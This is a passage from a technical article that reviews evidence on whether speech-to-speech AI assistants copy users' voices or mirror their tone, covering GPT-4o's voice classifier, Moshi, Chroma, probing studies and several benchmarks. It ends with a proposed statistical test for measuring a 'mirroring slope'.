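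OpenAI reported these results for the classifier:

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of wrong voices that the classifier caught, and precision is the share of the voices it flagged that were actually wrong. The second row covers roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages. The test material included other preset voices, recordings of people, and the clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from its prompt.

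OpenAI reports a recall of 1.0 but doesn't say how many examples it used. If a classifier catches all of 100 wrong voices, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. OpenAI also claims only that the system caught all "meaningful" deviations, and it doesn't define the word. A preset voice that had moved a little towards the user's timbre might not count.

The precision figure is harder to carry over to everyday use, because it depends on how common wrong voices are. Let *π* be the share of conversations that contain one, and *f* the share of normal conversations that set off a false alarm. With perfect recall:

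$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that *f* was about 4%. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the same classifier would have a precision of about 2%, and nearly all of its alarms would interrupt an assistant that was speaking normally. The figure of half is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't publish the mix, and *f* may be much lower. OpenAI concedes that the system disconnects more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English.

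The classifier also provides little evidence about whether the assistant mirrors the user's prosody. It has to accept the preset voice whether GPT-4o is telling a joke or offering condolences, so it can't treat every change of pace or mood as a change of speaker. If the woman's bright recording made the assistant speak faster and higher in its assigned voice, the classifier could miss this and every similar change, even with perfect recall for wrong voices.

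OpenAI's other tests of GPT-4o would probably have missed it too. OpenAI scored only the words of the replies, except where it needed to check the audio itself, as with voice copying. It also synthesised many of the spoken prompts, and acknowledged that these might not represent the range of intonation and emotion in real speech. In one set of tests, it used 27 English voice samples from a wide range of countries to check whether GPT-4o served different speakers equally well. GPT-4o was only marginally less accurate with these voices than with OpenAI's own preset voices as user input. Accuracy depended only on what GPT-4o said, so the result doesn't show whether its tone changed from speaker to speaker.

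### How Moshi keeps its voice

Kyutai relied on training data alone to keep Moshi's voice constant. Moshi's voice in the synthetic dialogues came from one actor, who recorded monologues in more than 70 speaking styles. Kyutai picked the user's voice at random for each dialogue, so copying the user's timbre, like copying the user's volume, would have made Moshi's predictions worse.

Moshi learned from the data to sound like one person, but the actor spoke in many styles, so that person could sound happy, angry or surprised.

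Moshi's first audio training encouraged something closer to voice copying. It put everyone in a recording into a single stream, so the model learnt to continue whoever was speaking, as AudioLM did. Kyutai later gave the user and Moshi separate streams, which probably helps because sound is no longer the only cue to which speech is Moshi's.

To test the result, Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They used a speaker recognition model to turn the voice in each of Moshi's segments into an embedding. They then checked whether the segment was closer to Moshi's first segment or to the other speaker's first segment:

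$$\cos(e_t, e_{\text{Moshi}}) > \cos(e_t, e_{\text{other}})$$

The team left out segments that began in the first 15 seconds, so that Moshi's opening turn would not be compared with itself. Of the remaining segments, 10,249 (98.7%) were closer to Moshi's own voice and 133 (1.3%) were closer to the other speaker's. The share closer to Moshi's own voice did not fall as the conversations went on, and was 98.4% for segments starting 20 to 25 seconds in and 99.3% for those starting at 40 to 45 seconds.

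Défossez and colleagues conclude that using a consistent voice in training is enough to guarantee "almost surely" that Moshi won't use another one, which is a bit strong. If Moshi really copied the user's voice in all 133 segments, and each reply carried the same independent risk, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 23% chance of including at least one copied voice. The true figure is probably lower, because speaker recognition makes mistakes, especially when two voices are alike or a segment is short. Listening to the 133 segments would help settle this, but the team doesn't report doing so.

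The test also didn't compare Moshi with a version trained on varying voices, so it can't show how much the constant voice contributed. The published breakdown by time stops at 45 seconds, but Moshi can hold a conversation for several minutes. The team doesn't mention adding the coughs and background noise that OpenAI linked to voice copying in GPT-4o.

The test also checks only whether each segment sounds closer to Moshi's starting voice or to the user's. If Moshi's timbre moved a third of the way towards the user's, the test would normally still count the segment as consistent. The 98.7% is therefore the share of segments that sounded closer to Moshi's starting voice than to the user's. The test could miss smaller shifts in timbre and most changes in pace or mood.

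### Voice copying in 2026

Accidental copying seems to have been less of a problem with GPT-Live. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), testers began before the model had any safety training and worked without the finished product's safeguards. The model was "policy-compliant by default" in areas including voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI could concentrate on other problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance.

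This is encouraging, but hard to compare with the GPT-4o results. OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts or failures, and "voice cloning" could refer mainly to users asking the model to imitate someone, whereas GPT-4o copied people who hadn't asked it to. A model without safety training may also have had plenty of other training. If GPT-Live had already learnt to converse in its assigned voices, it could have picked up the same habit as Moshi before any safety training.

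OpenAI checks GPT-Live's output during a conversation and can interrupt a reply or end the call. It doesn't say whether these checks still compare the output with the chosen voice, and it publishes no new precision or recall figures for that comparison.

Other developers want their models to copy voices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0*, present an open spoken dialogue model that can answer in any voice after receiving a few seconds of it. Chroma keeps this reference recording separate from the user's question:

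1. Chroma encodes the reference recording and its transcript, and puts them at the start of the sequence from which it will generate speech.
2. A "thinker", like those in the Qwen models, writes the reply and passes on the text and hidden states.
3. The speaking part generates two audio tokens for each text token, in the voice of the reference recording.
4. A smaller model adds the finer acoustic tokens, and a decoder modelled on Mimi's turns them all into sound.

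Chroma starts with a recording and generates more speech in the same voice, much as AudioLM did with its three-second prompts. Chroma's training strengthens this tendency, because the correct replies in its synthetic data always have the timbre of the reference recording. In Moshi's data, the best prediction was one actor's voice, whatever else was in the context. Both models produce audio tokens with transformers, and much of the difference in whose voice they produce comes from their training examples.

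Chroma copies voices closely, scoring 0.81 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.73 for the human baseline. A model can score above the human baseline because people vary from one recording to the next, while a model can stick closely to the recording it was given. Chroma also produces audio at a higher sampling rate than the rival systems in the comparison, which Chen and colleagues say helps preserve a speaker's characteristics.

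Listeners were less decisive. After hearing the reference, they chose Chroma as the better match in 40.6% of votes and the commercial system ElevenLabs in 42.4%, with the rest undecided. They preferred ElevenLabs for naturalness by 57.2% to 24.4%. Chen and colleagues argue that listeners' preference for natural speech hides Chroma's advantage in similarity. They support this with a small test in which listeners found ElevenLabs' output more natural than real recordings in 46 of 50 comparisons. The test shows that people don't always prefer the real voice, but not that Chroma's match was better.

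These tests measure how well Chroma copies the reference voice, but not whether the user's timbre leaks into the reply when the reference is someone else's voice. A strong leak seems unlikely because the user's audio reaches the speaking part only through the thinker's hidden states.

A developer could also deliberately use a recording of the user as the reference, and the woman would then hear about her sister's move in her own voice. Chen and colleagues warn of impersonation and fraud, and recommend requiring verifiable consent before anyone clones a voice. A classifier like OpenAI's wouldn't help here, because the woman's voice would be the one the developer had assigned.

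## Whether models use the tone they receive

When GPT-4o slipped into a tester's voice, the sound of the input had clearly reached the output. But that was a rare fault, and it reveals little about what models do with a user's tone in ordinary conversation. For the woman's bright recording to get a brighter answer because of how she sounds, three things have to happen:

1. The model keeps some information about her tone as it processes the recording.
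2. That information changes the reply.
3. The change makes the reply sound more like her.

A model can stop after the first step, or after the second, as the calm bank agent does.

### Comparing speech models with cascades

A February 2026 study by Billa tested whether models keep a speaker's tone and whether they use it. It covers four models that take in speech and answer in text: Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

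A model that relies only on the words should give the same answers when it receives a transcript instead of the audio. Billa therefore built a matching cascade for each of the three open models, combining Whisper with the language model on which the speech model is based. Ultravox's cascade, for example, is Whisper followed by Llama-3.1-8B. With a different language model, the two systems might disagree just because one reasons better. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement score was 0.78 with its matching cascade and 0.65 with a mismatched one.

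The score is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two systems give the same answer beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the systems agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. One task was to sort news stories into four topics. If the topics were equally common, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.93 would mean the systems agreed on about 95% of the stories.

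Synthetic voices read the news stories aloud. For emotion, Billa used 2,610 lines from *Friends* in the actors' own voices.

| Speech model | Agreement with its cascade on news topics (κ) | Agreement on emotion (κ) | Emotions identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 0.93 | 0.52 | 39.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.85 | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.85 | 0.23 | 30.2% |

On news topics, Ultravox behaves almost exactly like its cascade. Two cascades that differed only in the size of their Whisper model agreed about as closely, scoring 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks that depend on the words. When Ultravox and its cascade both got a topic wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model's reasoning.

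Agreement drops on emotion, as you would expect if the speech models were using tone. It would also drop if they were simply worse at the task, and their accuracy suggests they were. All three open models scored below the best cascade's 51.8%, although that cascade had the advantage of a newer language model, Qwen2.5, which makes this comparison less clean than the agreement scores. On sarcasm, Qwen2-Audio and its cascade hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.05, but Qwen2-Audio was right only 52.8% of the time on a yes-or-no question, little better than guessing.

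Gemini 2.0 Flash may be an exception. It did as well as the best cascade on emotion and better on sarcasm (68.1% to 60.0%). But its language model isn't public, so Billa couldn't build a matching cascade, and the lead may come from better reasoning about the words.

### Pitch and loudness inside the models

Billa also looked for the speaker's tone in the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, using linear probes. A linear probe estimates a feature of the voice, such as pitch, as a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state *h*:

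$$\hat{x} = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted on part of a set of 1,000 utterances, and the probe is tested on the rest. Its $R^2$ score on the test utterances is the share of the variation in pitch that it accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

| Model | Energy, first layer | Energy, last layer | Pitch, first layer | Pitch, last layer |
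|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Almost all the information about how loudly the woman speaks, and some about her pitch, would therefore reach the layer where the model chooses its next word. The probes may understate how much information gets through, because they miss anything the model encodes nonlinearly. They also can't show whether the model uses this information.

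A second method, the logit lens, shows which words are forming in the hidden states. The last step of a language model turns its final hidden state into a score for every possible token. Billa applied this step to the earlier layers too. In Ultravox, the tokens this produced at the audio positions were almost unrelated to the speaker's words until about halfway through the model, but by the last layer 34% of them appeared in the correct transcript. Where a speaker had mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". Ultravox thus develops something like a rough transcript, even though its design has no transcription stage.

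Billa then gave this rough text to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox at a kappa of 0.94, so a few recovered keywords were enough. On emotion, kappa was only 0.15, which Billa attributes to vocal cues that no text can convey. That explanation is doubtful, because agreement was just as low (0.14) on whether a sentence was positive or negative, which depends on the words. The text may have been too garbled for either task.

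### Removing the words or the tone

To find out which information the models need, Billa removed some of it while they were running. The method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), finds the directions in a hidden state from which a linear probe could predict a concept. It then subtracts whatever lies along them:

$$h' = h - Ph$$

The matrix *P* prevents any linear probe from recovering the concept from $h'$, while changing the hidden state as little as possible. If the model then does much worse, it was presumably using the removed information. Billa removed the information at nine layers at once, so that the model couldn't recover it from a layer where it remained.

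The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of removal. Removing random directions is a control that shows how much damage any removal of that size would do.

| Removed | Ultravox, news | Ultravox, emotion | Qwen2-Audio, news | Qwen2-Audio, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9 | 40.8 | 80.6 | 43.5 |
| Text (159 directions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pitch and energy (2 directions) | 70.0 | 37.7 | 75.1 | 25.5 |
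| Random (159 directions) | 78.9 | 18.9 | 74.0 | 19.1 |

Without the text directions, both models scored zero. Guessing among four topics would get about a quarter right, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. This shows that they need text-like information, but they may use other information too.

Removing pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's score on emotion by only 3.1 points. Billa concludes that the model has acoustic information but mostly doesn't use it. However, the same removal lowered the score on news by 12.9 points, which is a reason for caution because the pitch of a voice has no bearing on a story's topic. Billa suggests that the probe picked up quirks of the synthetic voices. In Qwen2-Audio, removing pitch and energy also damaged the information about the words.

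Removing two acoustic directions lowered Qwen2-Audio's emotion score by 18 points, but removing 159 random directions lowered it by 24.4 points and Ultravox's by 21.9. The 18-point drop therefore doesn't clearly show that Qwen2-Audio uses tone, because recognising emotion seems to suffer from almost any disturbance, as Billa acknowledges. Removing two random directions would have been a fairer control than removing 159. Without that control, the evidence that tone goes unused is reasonable for Ultravox and unclear for Qwen2-Audio. It also covers only pitch and energy, not pauses, pace or a breathy voice.

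All four models answer in text, so these results don't directly show how a reply sounds. In a design like Qwen3-Omni, the user's tone could still affect the talker even if it did not affect the thinker.

### Detecting hesitation without acting on it

Models also make little use of tone in behavioural tests. LISTEN, a 2025 study by Jingyi Chen and colleagues, compared how much audio models rely on words and on vocal cues to recognise emotion. According to Billa, it shows that the models depend on the transcript even for this task.

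*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's voice changes what an assistant decides to do. In one of its 480 scenarios, a simulated user asks for a cheap flight but doesn't at first mention a preference for daytime travel. The assistant suggests a flight at the wrong time. In one version, the user answers, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, the user says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. An assistant that responds to the hesitation should ask another question before settling on the flight. The assistant succeeds if its final choice is the best of 11 options.

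The team tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio. When some of the user's needs were missing from the words, the two models' average success rates were:

| What the model received | Success |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgement of whether the user was satisfied | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct answer to that question | 40.5% |

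Adding the audio made almost no difference, although the hesitation was detectable. When asked directly whether a user sounded satisfied, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 85% of the time, compared with 92% for human listeners, but it rarely acted on the user's tone during the conversation.

Writing the judgement down helped a lot, and so did ordinary emotion labels from a separate classifier, which raised success to 32.5%. A cascade that uses a label as its side channel, like X-Talk, may therefore respond to a user's tone more than a model that receives the audio itself.

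Some of the gain may have come from simply reminding the models to consider the user's satisfaction. In a smaller test with five text-only language models, Liu and colleagues labelled every answer "unresolved", regardless of whether the label was correct. Success still rose from 34.8% to 53.3%, though correct labels raised it to 68.1%. The team didn't try having the speech models write the same judgement from the transcript alone, so it's unclear how much the audio contributed. Both speech models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so newer assistants may do better.

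*Hear2Act* scores decisions, which don't show whether an assistant mirrors the user, because it can react to hesitation by asking a question without sounding hesitant itself. Liu and colleagues name two other benchmarks, StyleTalk and ParaS2S, that keep the words fixed, vary the speaking style and evaluate the next response. These are closer to a test of mirroring, which would also have to measure whether the response sounded more like the user.

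### Losing a tone over several turns

An assistant can mirror its user throughout a conversation only if it can control its own delivery for that long. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) asked models to adopt a style, such as sad or fast speech, at the start of a conversation and keep to it. Each model had 1,000 conversations with a simulated user, covering ten styles and 100 topics, and replied four times in each.

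If $F_j$ is the percentage of replies in turn *j* that have the requested style, the average loss after the first turn is:

$$D = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=2}^{4} \max(F_1 - F_j,\ 0)$$

For sad speech, the loss was 65.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 26.7 for GPT-4o, 21.3 for Gemini Live and 14.0 for Step-Audio 2 mini. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-Omni, lost about as much as Step-Audio 2 mini. These figures are approximate, because the program that judged emotion agreed only moderately with human listeners (κ = 0.48). The team measured speaking rate directly, and the gap in rate between "fast" and "slow" conversations also shrank from turn to turn.

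When asked, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Live could still repeat the instruction nearly every time. Having GPT-4o mini restate the instruction before each reply cut its loss for sad speech from 65.3 to 30.3 points. As in *Hear2Act*, a model made better use of information about tone after putting that information into words.

Most of the models tended towards a happy or neutral voice unless told otherwise. If that default interferes with following an explicit instruction, it would probably also interfere with mirroring a sad user. But in Step-Audio 2 mini, the share of attention going to the words of the instruction also fell, from over 8% in the first reply to under 0.6% in the fourth. A user's sad tone wouldn't face the same problem, because it would be present in each new recording.

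The drift might partly be mirroring. The simulated user had a synthetic voice, and if it sounded neutral or cheerful, a model that mirrored it would have lost its sad tone. Lin and colleagues varied the instruction but not the user's tone, so they can't tell mirroring from a return to the default voice.

Moving the instruction from the user's first message to the system message lowered GPT-4o's first-turn success with sad speech by about 30 points. Most models barely followed instructions about speed, so a developer could not have relied on them to follow a system message such as "keep a steady pace, however fast the user talks."

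### Training a voice to match or to suit

Billa blames training more than architecture for models not using the tone they receive, and proposes training them on pairs of recordings that have the same words but different prosody. Such training could aim for a reply that matches the user's tone or for one that suits it.

Let *x* be how far a feature of the user's voice, such as pace, is above or below its usual level, and let *r* be the same for the assistant. These two rewards are simplified illustrations, not formulas that any developer has published:

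$$\text{matching} = -(r - x)^2, \qquad \text{suitability} = -\bigl(r - g(x, c)\bigr)^2$$

The matching reward is highest when the assistant's tone changes exactly as much as the user's, which gives a mirroring slope of 1. In the suitability reward, *g* stands for how a good listener would respond to that voice in context *c*, so the slope is positive if the woman has happy news and negative if the bank's customer is shouting. A model that had learnt to suit its users could respond strongly to their tone and still have an average slope near zero, because the positive and negative slopes would cancel out.

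#### Amazon's Nova Sonic

Amazon's technical report on Nova Sonic, its 2025 speech-to-speech model, says the model adapts its speech to the user's tone and style. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Sonic, a new speech-to-speech model* (2025) claims that the response can "align with" the context and content of the user's speech, which could mean that the response matches them or that it suits them.

Amazon's examples mostly suggest that the assistant chooses a tone that suits the user's rather than copying it. In one from the launch announcement, a customer planning a trip to Hawaii goes from excited to worried about the cost, and the assistant becomes more reassuring. In GeekWire's report on the launch, an angry caller might hear a calm, steady voice and an excited one might get a more upbeat response, which is the only one of the three responses that would be mirroring.

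It is less clear what the training rewarded, because Amazon used demonstrations, reinforcement learning and preference tuning to improve the "quality and expressiveness" of the speech without explaining how it scored responses to tone. Its listening test doesn't settle this, since the instructions didn't ask about tone, although some annotators may have given credit for a fitting one. They heard 200 spoken requests, each with a reply from Nova Sonic and one from a rival, and chose the more natural and better reply overall. With a feminine American voice, Nova Sonic won 56.9% of comparisons with GPT-4o and lost 35.7%. For the American English voices, Amazon also prompted every model to be "lively and playful" and to talk quickly, which left less room for the user's tone to affect the replies.

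Amazon's safety tests checked that the model kept to its assigned voice and did not imitate anyone, and that its tone stayed appropriate and did not become manipulative. Amazon therefore treats adapting to the user's mood as a selling point and voice copying as a fault. *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic*, AWS's publicity for the next model, likewise describes the first generation as responding to how users spoke as well as what they said. Nova 2 Sonic came out on 2 December 2025, according to AWS's model card, and AWS set 14 September 2026 as the end-of-life date for the original.

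#### Gemini's affective dialogue

Google built a similar feature, "affective dialog", into some of its Live models and lets developers turn it on. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says that with the feature on, the model tries to understand and respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. This doesn't necessarily mean mirroring, since a calm answer to an angry person would also fit the description. *Gemini Live API overview*, in a copy of Google's documentation on another site, comes closer to describing mirroring. It says the model adapts its style and tone "to match the user's input expression". But "match" is a loosely chosen verb in a list of features, so it is weak evidence of what Google trained the model to do.

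A switch lets anyone studying mirroring compare the same model with the feature on and off, but not every model has one. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API*, a guide for developers, warns that Gemini 3.1 Live doesn't support the switch, although Gemini 2.5 did. The later model may still respond to tone, since a native-audio model could do so without a special setting.

#### WavAlign

*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest statement of a training target. The researchers trained two open speech models, VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score their spoken replies. The criteria in the prompt for scoring sound are whether the emotional tone fits the scene and whether the pace is comfortable, so replies are scored on suitability and don't have to match the user's voice. A quiet answer to a shouting customer could get full marks, and an assistant that copied a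 very fast speaker would probably lose some.

These scores don't shape the voice directly, though. With so many speech tokens in a reply, a single score gives little indication of which ones made it good or bad. When Chen and colleagues applied one common form of preference training to all of VITA-Audio's tokens, its score for expressive speech fell from 2.55 to 1.22 out of 5. They therefore combined two kinds of training:

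$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{demonstrations}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward, text tokens only}}$$

The first part teaches the model to imitate example replies in both words and sound. The second uses the scores to adjust only its choice of text tokens. The weight *λ* rises when at least one of the model's attempts is good and the attempts' scores clearly differ, but it never exceeds 0.8, so the examples always contribute to training. Text and speech share the model's parameters, so a change to the text can affect the speech indirectly. But the model learns its voice mainly from the examples, so like GPT-Talker it can pick up any mirroring they contain, even though the scoring prompt doesn't include matching as a criterion.

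The combined method raised VITA-Audio's score for expressive speech to 2.91. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge in both training and this test, so the model may partly have learnt to produce speech that Gemini scores highly. Human listeners judged the new version more natural in 66.2% of comparisons and the original in 20.0%.

Automatic judges agree only weakly with people about how speech sounds. Chen and colleagues had people and several automatic judges rate repeated answers to the same question. For VITA-Audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the answers correlated with the human ranking at 0.50 on content but only 0.15 on sound. The best judge they tried reached 0.29 on sound. A developer who used such judges to reward a suitable tone directly would be training the model on a very noisy signal.

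Matching is easier to score, because software can measure pitch, pace and loudness in both voices without anyone having to decide what a good listener would do. But *WavAlign*, Amazon's technical report, Billa's study, *Hear2Act* and *Style Amnesia* don't measure how much any model's voice changes when the user's does (its mirroring slope).

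## How to test each design for mirroring

To measure a mirroring slope, a tester has to vary the user's voice, keep the words the same, and measure the sound of the replies. *RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It gave PersonaPlex, Nvidia's model built on Moshi, the same user lines in synthetic voices that sounded neutral, angry, sad or happy. The user's tone affected how well the model played its assigned role. For example, the model met 50.4% of the criteria for staying in character with a sad user and 56.0% with an angry one. The score for the emotion in its own voice hardly changed (9.5 to 10.0 out of 100).

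This is weaker evidence against mirroring than it looks, because a reply earned points only if its emotion was one that annotators had approved for the scene. If PersonaPlex sounded angrier with angry users in scenes where the annotators wanted sadness, its score would stay the same. Wang and colleagues also give only one figure per tone and don't estimate how much it would vary if they reran the conversations.

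### The fixed-words test

The following procedure is a proposal. It combines steps that researchers have mostly used separately.

1. Choose about 20 sentences that people could say in several moods, such as "My sister moves to Canada on Friday."
2. Have several speakers record each sentence at three or more speeds, and make further sets that vary in pitch and in loudness.
3. Check that each recording has the intended delivery and that a speech recogniser writes the same transcript for every version of a sentence.
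4. Send the audio files straight to the assistant in random order, starting a new conversation each time, until every delivery has at least 100 replies.
5. Measure the pace, pitch, loudness and timbre of each reply.
6. Regress each prosodic feature of the replies on the same feature of the recordings. The result is the mirroring slope. (Timbre needs a different comparison.)

The wording of the test sentences should not reveal the speaker's mood. *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), which tests whether assistants remember how users sounded, had a text model try to answer each question from the transcript alone, revised or dropped the questions the model got right, and removed wording that gave away the emotion. For mirroring, you could ask a text model to guess the speaker's mood from each sentence and drop the sentences where it guesses reliably.

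Every delivery uses the same words, so a sad sentence can't create a slope by itself. But it can hide one if the assistant answers "My dog died" gently however the user says it. A request such as "Explain it slowly" can also hide a slope, because it sets the pace of the answer however fast the user speaks.

The transcript check should include punctuation, which can carry part of the delivery into the text. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how models use prosody, describes preparing its transcripts so that the final punctuation doesn't reveal the delivery. If some transcripts differ, it is better to analyse the replies to them separately than to discard those replies, because in a plain cascade they could account for all of the mirroring.

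Testers who synthesise the recordings also have to check that the synthetic speech carries the intended tone. For *Hear2Act*, Liu and colleagues confirmed that satisfied and hesitant users still sounded different after synthesis before they tested any assistant.

Another difficulty is that people rarely change one feature of their speech at a time. *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 hours of conversation and found that people who sounded more excited varied their pitch more (a correlation of 0.54) and spoke slightly faster (0.19). So if an assistant speeds up after the woman's bright recording, it could be responding to her pitch. Software such as Praat can change one feature while leaving the others roughly unchanged. The tester should still measure the result, because Praat's changes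 to speaking rate sometimes shifted the pitch in Levitan's system.

### Measuring the voices

There are two common measures of pace. If a stretch of speech has *N* syllables and lasts *T* seconds, of which *P* seconds are pauses, then:

$$\text{speech rate} = \frac{N}{T}, \qquad \text{articulation rate} = \frac{N}{T - P}$$

Hallur and colleagues count words instead of syllables, and treat any gap of at least 0.2 seconds as a pause. Suppose the woman's sad recording contains a pause of 0.8 seconds. Her eleven syllables in four seconds give a speech rate of 2.75 syllables per second and, with the pause excluded, an articulation rate of 3.4. Measuring both rates is useful because an assistant could copy her pauses without stretching its words.

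Short replies give poor estimates of pace. Hallur and colleagues cite research that found a speaker's rate takes about 12 seconds of speech to settle. The reply "That's a big change. Are you helping her pack?" has ten syllables and lasts just over two seconds. A tester can choose sentences that invite longer replies, or average over many short ones.

Pitch has to be measured against each speaker's usual level. In the same conversations, the median pitch was 122 Hz for voices that a classifier labelled male and 201 Hz for those it labelled female. A regression on raw pitch would therefore mix up two effects. An assistant might use a higher voice with people whose voices are naturally high, or raise its voice when a particular person does. Semitones relative to the speaker's own average isolate the second effect:

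$$x = 12 \log_2 \frac{f}{\bar{f}}$$

Here *f* is the pitch of one recording and $\bar{f}$ is the speaker's average pitch. A rise from 120 to 144 Hz and a rise from 200 to 240 Hz are both about 3.2 semitones. In their study of the tourist dialogues, Chen and colleagues instead subtracted each speaker's mean and divided by that speaker's standard deviation. This works for people, but if an assistant's pitch barely varies, dividing by its small standard deviation would make trivial changes look large.

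Loudness in decibels also needs a personal baseline. Phones and calling apps often adjust the volume automatically, so the difference in loudness between a murmur and a shout may never reach the assistant. This is one reason to send it the audio files directly.

The usual tool for measuring timbre is a speaker embedding, the list of numbers that a speaker recognition model computes for a voice. *Bayesian Speech Synthesizers Can Learn from Multiple Teachers* (2025) cites evidence that these embeddings track prosody less well than the middle layers of general speech models do. They are therefore useful for separating timbre from mood and pace, though a poor measure of mood or pace themselves.

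One possible measure uses two people, *A* and *B*, who record the same sentence in a neutral tone. If $e_A$ is the embedding of *A*'s voice, and $e_{R(A)}$ and $e_{R(B)}$ are the embeddings of the assistant's replies to each person, then:

$$C = \cos(e_{R(A)}, e_A) - \cos(e_{R(B)}, e_A)$$

*C* averages zero if the user's timbre has no effect on the assistant's. A positive average means replies to *A* sound more like *A* than replies to *B* do. Unlike Kyutai's test of Moshi's voice, *C* would also detect a small drift.

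### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Users say the same sentences at three speeds, and the second column shows the average speed of the assistant's replies. A separate synthesiser then reads those replies aloud from the text alone, and the third column shows its speeds.

| User (syllables per second) | Assistant | Fixed synthesiser reading the same replies |
|---|---|---|
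| 3.0 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| 4.5 | 4.35 | 4.35 |
| 6.0 | 4.50 | 4.40 |

The regression fits a straight line, in which *x* is the user's rate, *r* is the assistant's, *β* is the mirroring slope and *ε* is whatever the line leaves unexplained:

$$r = \alpha + \beta x + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta = \frac{4.50 - 4.20}{6.0 - 3.0} = 0.10$$

The assistant speaks 0.1 syllables per second faster for each syllable per second the user speeds up. When the user speaks twice as fast, the assistant speaks about 7% faster.

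Few people would notice a change that small in one conversation, and ordinary variation between replies could easily hide it. Suppose individual replies scatter around the line by 0.4 syllables per second. With *n* replies at each of the three speeds, the standard error of the slope is:

$$\text{SE}(\beta) = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{4.5\,n}}$$

With one reply per speed, the error is 0.19, nearly twice the slope. With 100 replies per speed, it falls to 0.019, small enough to show that the slope is above zero.

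Failing to find a slope doesn't prove that there is none. To support a claim of no meaningful mirroring, a tester could choose the smallest slope that would matter, such as 0.05, and test whether the true slope lies between −0.05 and 0.05. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of equivalence test to show that switching to a weaker language model left most of a cascade's role-playing scores about the same.

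The fixed synthesiser receives no information about the user's voice, so it can speed up only because the wording of the replies changed. Its slope is (4.40 − 4.30) / 3.0, or about 0.033, which leaves about 0.067 of the 0.10 slope that the wording doesn't explain. The users' words never changed, so the whole 0.10 is acoustic mirroring, but roughly a third of it passed through the wording of the replies.

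This split is approximate, because the fixed synthesiser may respond to wording more or less strongly than the assistant's own voice does. If the assistant slows down more than the synthesiser for sympathetic sentences, some of the 0.067 is due to the text. The two influences may also interact, for example if a fast user speeds up the assistant's cheerful replies but not its sad ones. Both slopes also have sampling errors. Subtracting the synthesiser's rate from the assistant's for each reply, and regressing the difference on the user's rate, gives the same 0.067 with a standard error.

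It helps to fit a separate slope for each mood, because opposite responses to different moods can cancel out in a single slope. *Sympatheia* (2026) presents an emotionally adaptive voice assistant that is meant to answer a very angry user in a calm, firm, controlled way. An assistant that does this shouldn't get louder as an angry user does, even if it gets louder with a happy one. Listeners in that study rated how well each reply suited the user's emotion. Such ratings can show whether a response to tone is good, but they don't measure its slope.

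### Why recordings work better than live conversation

People's impressions of a voice assistant are a poor guide to whether it responds to their tone. Wu and colleagues describe a system at Amazon that more than 40,000 managers have used to practise difficult conversations with a simulated employee. One manager praised it for "picking up my varied tone". The system is a cascade in which only text passes from the recogniser to the language model, so the manager may have meant a tone that was clear from the words.

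A recording of a user can't adapt to the assistant, so if the assistant's voice changes with the recording, the influence must run from the user to the assistant. Measuring both voices in a live conversation doesn't establish this, because users adapt to the assistant too. In the tourist dialogues, the user's variation in loudness tracked the agent's as closely as the agent's tracked the user's, so we can't tell from the correlations who was following whom.

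Two voices can also become alike without either following the other. Levitan gives the example of two people who both speak loudly on a subway platform because of the noise. She used conversations recorded in a soundproof booth, and excluded overlapping turns so that one speaker's voice would not leak into the other's channel.

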